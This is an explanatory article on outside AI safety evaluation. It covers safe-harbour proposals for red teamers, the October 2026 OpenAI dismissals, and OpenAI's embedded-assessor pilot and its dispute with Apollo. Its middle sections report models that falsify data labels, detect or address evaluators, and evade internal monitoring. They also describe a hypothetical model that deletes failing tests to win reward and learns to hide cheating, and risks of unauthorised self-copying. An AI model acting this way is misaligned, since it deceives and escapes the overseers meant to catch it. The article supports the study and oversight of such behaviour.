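Some researchers want companies to promise to protect people who test models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on researchers who test public products without an invitation. Companies' terms of use often forbid what red teamers have to do, such as getting a model to produce harmful text, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

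The paper proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. Companies may struggle to tell researchers from criminals posing as them, so the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

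In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws, along with disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security holes. They also want a shared centre to pass reports on to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

These proposals would do little for invited testers, who already have permission to attack the model but may not be able to publish. Researchers with ordinary accounts can usually publish but may lose their accounts, so the two groups need different promises.

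Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules. They also agree not to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse. The provision concerns monitoring after release, so it doesn't override an NDA for pre-release tests. Developers could easily put a similar deadline in those NDAs, perhaps counting from the launch. This would still let them remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but would prevent them from blocking a report by never responding.

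### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026 a dispute broke out over what a developer's staff may tell outside assessors. OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack.

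OpenAI first accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Eight days later, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

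Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they write that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story about GPT-6 Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

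Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he made every effort to follow them.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter describes him as checking with his managers and removing sensitive details before he shared material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
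- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have fired Korbak for telling METR something he wasn't authorised to share, and sincerely see that as a matter of trust rather than safety, while Korbak may have sincerely thought he was authorised, if the rules were unfinished. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what he told METR. Of the three, only Korbak says OpenAI gave METR as the reason, so it isn't established that OpenAI fired all three for leaking to METR.

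The dismissals could affect testers whichever side is right. Outside assessors depend on employees to answer their questions, and METR's correspondence with Anthropic helped it find the error in the staff survey. Employees who don't know which answers could get them fired will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be worthwhile even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI still let embedded assessors start work in November.

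California's whistleblower rules would be of limited use to an employee in Korbak's position. They protect certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but METR is not an authority or part of the company.

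## How much more do embedded assessors see?

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had often tested OpenAI's models before release. The others were Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models. Two months earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and critics soon argued that the four organisations weren't getting it.

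### Why test from the inside?

Outside assessors have mostly tested models shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons such tests can miss serious dangers.

A test in the week before launch would come too late to prevent some harms, because AI companies use their models internally, often long before they release them. During that time, a model that works against its developers could run copies of itself inside the company without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

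Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, it matters whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and what staff do when they see something alarming. A tester who only sends prompts to the model learns nothing about either. METR reported in October 2026 that deep access to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents had revealed several ways for an agent to evade it.

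Finally, models increasingly notice when they are being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36% of runs, according to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever did, but it often remarked that it was in a test, which makes the improvement harder to trust. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Apollo tested in October, also misbehaved less than its predecessors, but at one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". An assessor inside the company can look at records of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

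Training records may help even more. Suppose a model's training task is to repair a program, and an automatic checker gives it a point if the program passes its tests. The model deletes the tests that fail and gets the point. If this happens often enough, training teaches the model to cheat. The developer then penalises the cheating it can see, and the model learns to cheat less visibly. Testing the final version may reveal nothing wrong, but an assessor with the training records can find the task that taught the model to cheat and see what the developer did about it.

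Apollo Research wants outsiders to do this routinely, in what it calls training-run assessments. The assessors would examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, records of the model's attempts at those tasks, and the developer's response to warning signs.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught it.

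An embedded assessor might not have caught the attack. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider is likely to get, and they didn't prevent it. An assessor adds something only if they have the time and freedom to look where the staff haven't. Transluce also cautions that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public scrutiny, and it plans to continue doing fully public research.

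### The promises of September

Anthropic was the first to pledge to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Altman followed on 12 September. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found.

The following week Anthropic named its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the money for such work should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

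Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Constantin contrasts this commercial relationship with product safety checks in Europe, where the checking bodies have no commercial stake in the product. Accenture has owned Faculty, the London firm that leads its evaluation work, only since January 2026.

Anthropic deserves some credit for pointing out the problem itself. If Anthropic can't easily cancel the five-year contract, Accenture might also be less nervous about criticising its client than an evaluator who has to win new work every few months. Still, $1 billion is an awkwardly large sum for an examiner to receive from the company it examines.

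OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's promise. The company said it would let outside groups assess models during training and internal evaluation instead of only before launch. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research, among others, but it did not announce any partners or set terms of access. Evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, as some had before.

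The same day, OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. It sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for carrying it out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains two of the document's terms. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, along with the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must also state the remaining risk.

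For instance, a company might claim that its monitoring would detect a model trying to switch off logging during internal programming work. An assessor could try to produce a counterexample, or check whether the monitoring was running on all the machines the claim covers.

OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases at every stage, from training to public release. It wants them to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether OpenAI's training methods reward deception or evading restrictions. Assessors would also test safeguards with grey-box access, including authorised tests of how agents behave under realistic conditions when they meet access controls and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

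Checking a specific claim is easier than deciding whether a model is safe in general. But the company writes the claims, so assessors may overlook a danger the claims don't cover, just as testers may overlook whatever a briefing leaves out. OpenAI seems aware of this, since the document says access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed".

### What the four agreed to

In November OpenAI said the embedded assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table gives the known terms for each organisation.

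| Assessor | What it studies | Staff and time | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased; training data and evaluation results; monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports, with confidential details removed if OpenAI asks |
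| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December; number of staff unannounced | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |
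| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals during training | Interpretability researchers; time unclear | The internals of models | Some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the behaviour it is looking for as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will examine four claims:

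- Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

One report covers the first claim and another covers the other three. The claims are hard to support because a single counterexample would refute any of them, and finding none is weak evidence unless Apollo has searched widely.

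METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned it a reward. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can decide what to investigate within it and design its own experiments. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

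Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than its models. This may be the most efficient use of six weeks, because if those tests fail to detect deception, every reassuring result OpenAI has based on them becomes less convincing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can also run some of its own tests, and that it expects a more complete assessment with deeper access to follow in early 2027.

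Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about any internal-only model. This restriction goes against the argument for embedding, because the public will learn only about released models, while Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

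Goodfire's work is closer to ordinary consulting, since it will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good otherwise. The refusal suggests some independence of mind. But Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI considered buying it, so it's hard to regard it as an outside check in the way that Transluce is.

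Transluce isn't accepting payment, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. It is less clear whether OpenAI is paying the other three.

### The rules inside the building

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for how assessors work on the company's premises. The assessors' announcements show what several of these protocols mean in practice.

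The protocols first cover scope, which OpenAI and the assessors can adjust as the work goes on. Transluce, for example, may ask for more access whenever it needs it. This arrangement is more flexible than a short test before launch, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request.

Transluce staff work on site in a secure environment. OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but they could also serve as a pretext for excluding a troublesome critic, so it would help if assessors reported how many people OpenAI had turned down.

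If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, it can approach the committee directly. Nathan Labenz had no formal route like this in 2022. The committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so Transluce can't appeal to anyone outside the organisation.

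Apollo's rules for talking to OpenAI employees are rather strict. OpenAI approves some employees in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the protocols call an attestation.

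Suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring was off for a week during training. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and, if it found one, publish that finding subject to redaction. Without those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn about the missing week.

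Attestation is defensible because an engineer may be wrong about what happened in another team. Approving employees in advance is harder to defend, since the people most worth hearing from may be those nobody thought to put on the list. But employees on the list know they are allowed to talk, which matters after the October dismissals at OpenAI.

The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally makes people wait before moving between conflicting jobs, such as from assessing a company to working for it. AI safety is a small field where the same organisations keep recruiting from one another, so an assessor hoping for a job at OpenAI might be tempted to go easy on it.

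The last protocol concerns publication. Under OpenAI's principles from September, developers get time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. Transluce has to give OpenAI its report in advance but doesn't mention a deadline for OpenAI's response.

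OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. That evidence can matter a lot to readers. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report on the attack, unlike METR's, contained essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words.

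### Meta-transparency

Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has similar rights. It will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say whether redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations.

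This is a change from the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which made the agreement's own terms confidential. An assessor under those terms could report that it had found no sign of deception, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to add that the contract had kept it from looking at half the records. Without that information, readers would have had trouble judging how thorough the search was.

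Suppose that in the pilot, Transluce asks OpenAI for transcripts from ten internal tests, gets six, and finds no serious fault in those. The right would let Transluce report both numbers. A sensible reader would then treat the other four tests as unexamined, and might wonder why OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has a reason to grant the request, because a refusal will look bad.

Meta-transparency can't supply the missing evidence, though, and a company may prefer looking secretive to revealing something worse. It also works only if assessors are willing to complain about a company they want to work with again.

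### Is this employee-level access?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported two days after the announcement that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She valued those conversations because "they help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

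OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad argued on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it had chosen the ones that mattered most for judging important safety claims.

The assessors don't claim to have employee-level access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo took part anyway, presumably because limited access now might lead to better access later.

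Mowshowitz thinks people should be happy that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but clear that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. It bothers him that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under what he calls the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge. He reads this as a retreat and hopes he is wrong. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Some weeks earlier, two of the researchers dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had criticised the state of independent audits in an interview reported in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026).

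The critics are right about the promise. Even if OpenAI's employees can't open every system, they can read what colleagues write and ask someone at lunch why a test was cancelled, and so learn about things they didn't know to ask for. An assessor with a fixed list of records and contacts will mostly find problems where OpenAI or the assessor already thought to look.

OpenAI has security reasons not to give dozens of outsiders full access to its Slack, which must contain a great deal unrelated to safety. But it could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring, while keeping the same right to redact what they publish. That would bring the programme much closer to what Altman described without exposing the rest of its Slack.

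Whether assessors have enough access to answer the questions they have taken on matters more for their conclusions than whether that access resembles an employee's. By early December, Apollo doubted that the access was enough.

### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the disagreement became public when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

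Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Asked about the complaint, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had promised in its November announcement, which already promised less than Altman had pledged. It considered the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

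Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first, including "selected" models and checkpoints. Starting with one part of one model's training could just about fit that description. But Meinke complained about the full scope, and outsiders can't tell from the two statements what OpenAI has offered for the second stage.

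If Meinke is right, most of the assessment becomes impossible. Records from one part of one model's training could reveal a reward for subversion in that part, but they couldn't establish that the rest of training had none. They would also provide almost no evidence about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could still publish a negative finding about the part it saw, but people might easily mistake it for a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

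If Chen is right, Apollo's complaint was premature, but Apollo had good reason to raise it early. It has four months in total, so it can't spend many weeks negotiating and still do the work. The dispute also shows meta-transparency working to some extent, because Apollo could tell the public about the limits before it had any results to report.

Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can host independent groups like Apollo instead. That argument is hard to sustain if those groups say they can't do the job with the access they get.

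As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, and none of the four assessors seems to have published findings from its embedded work. Transluce was due to begin six weeks of embedded work that month and should finish around mid-January 2027.
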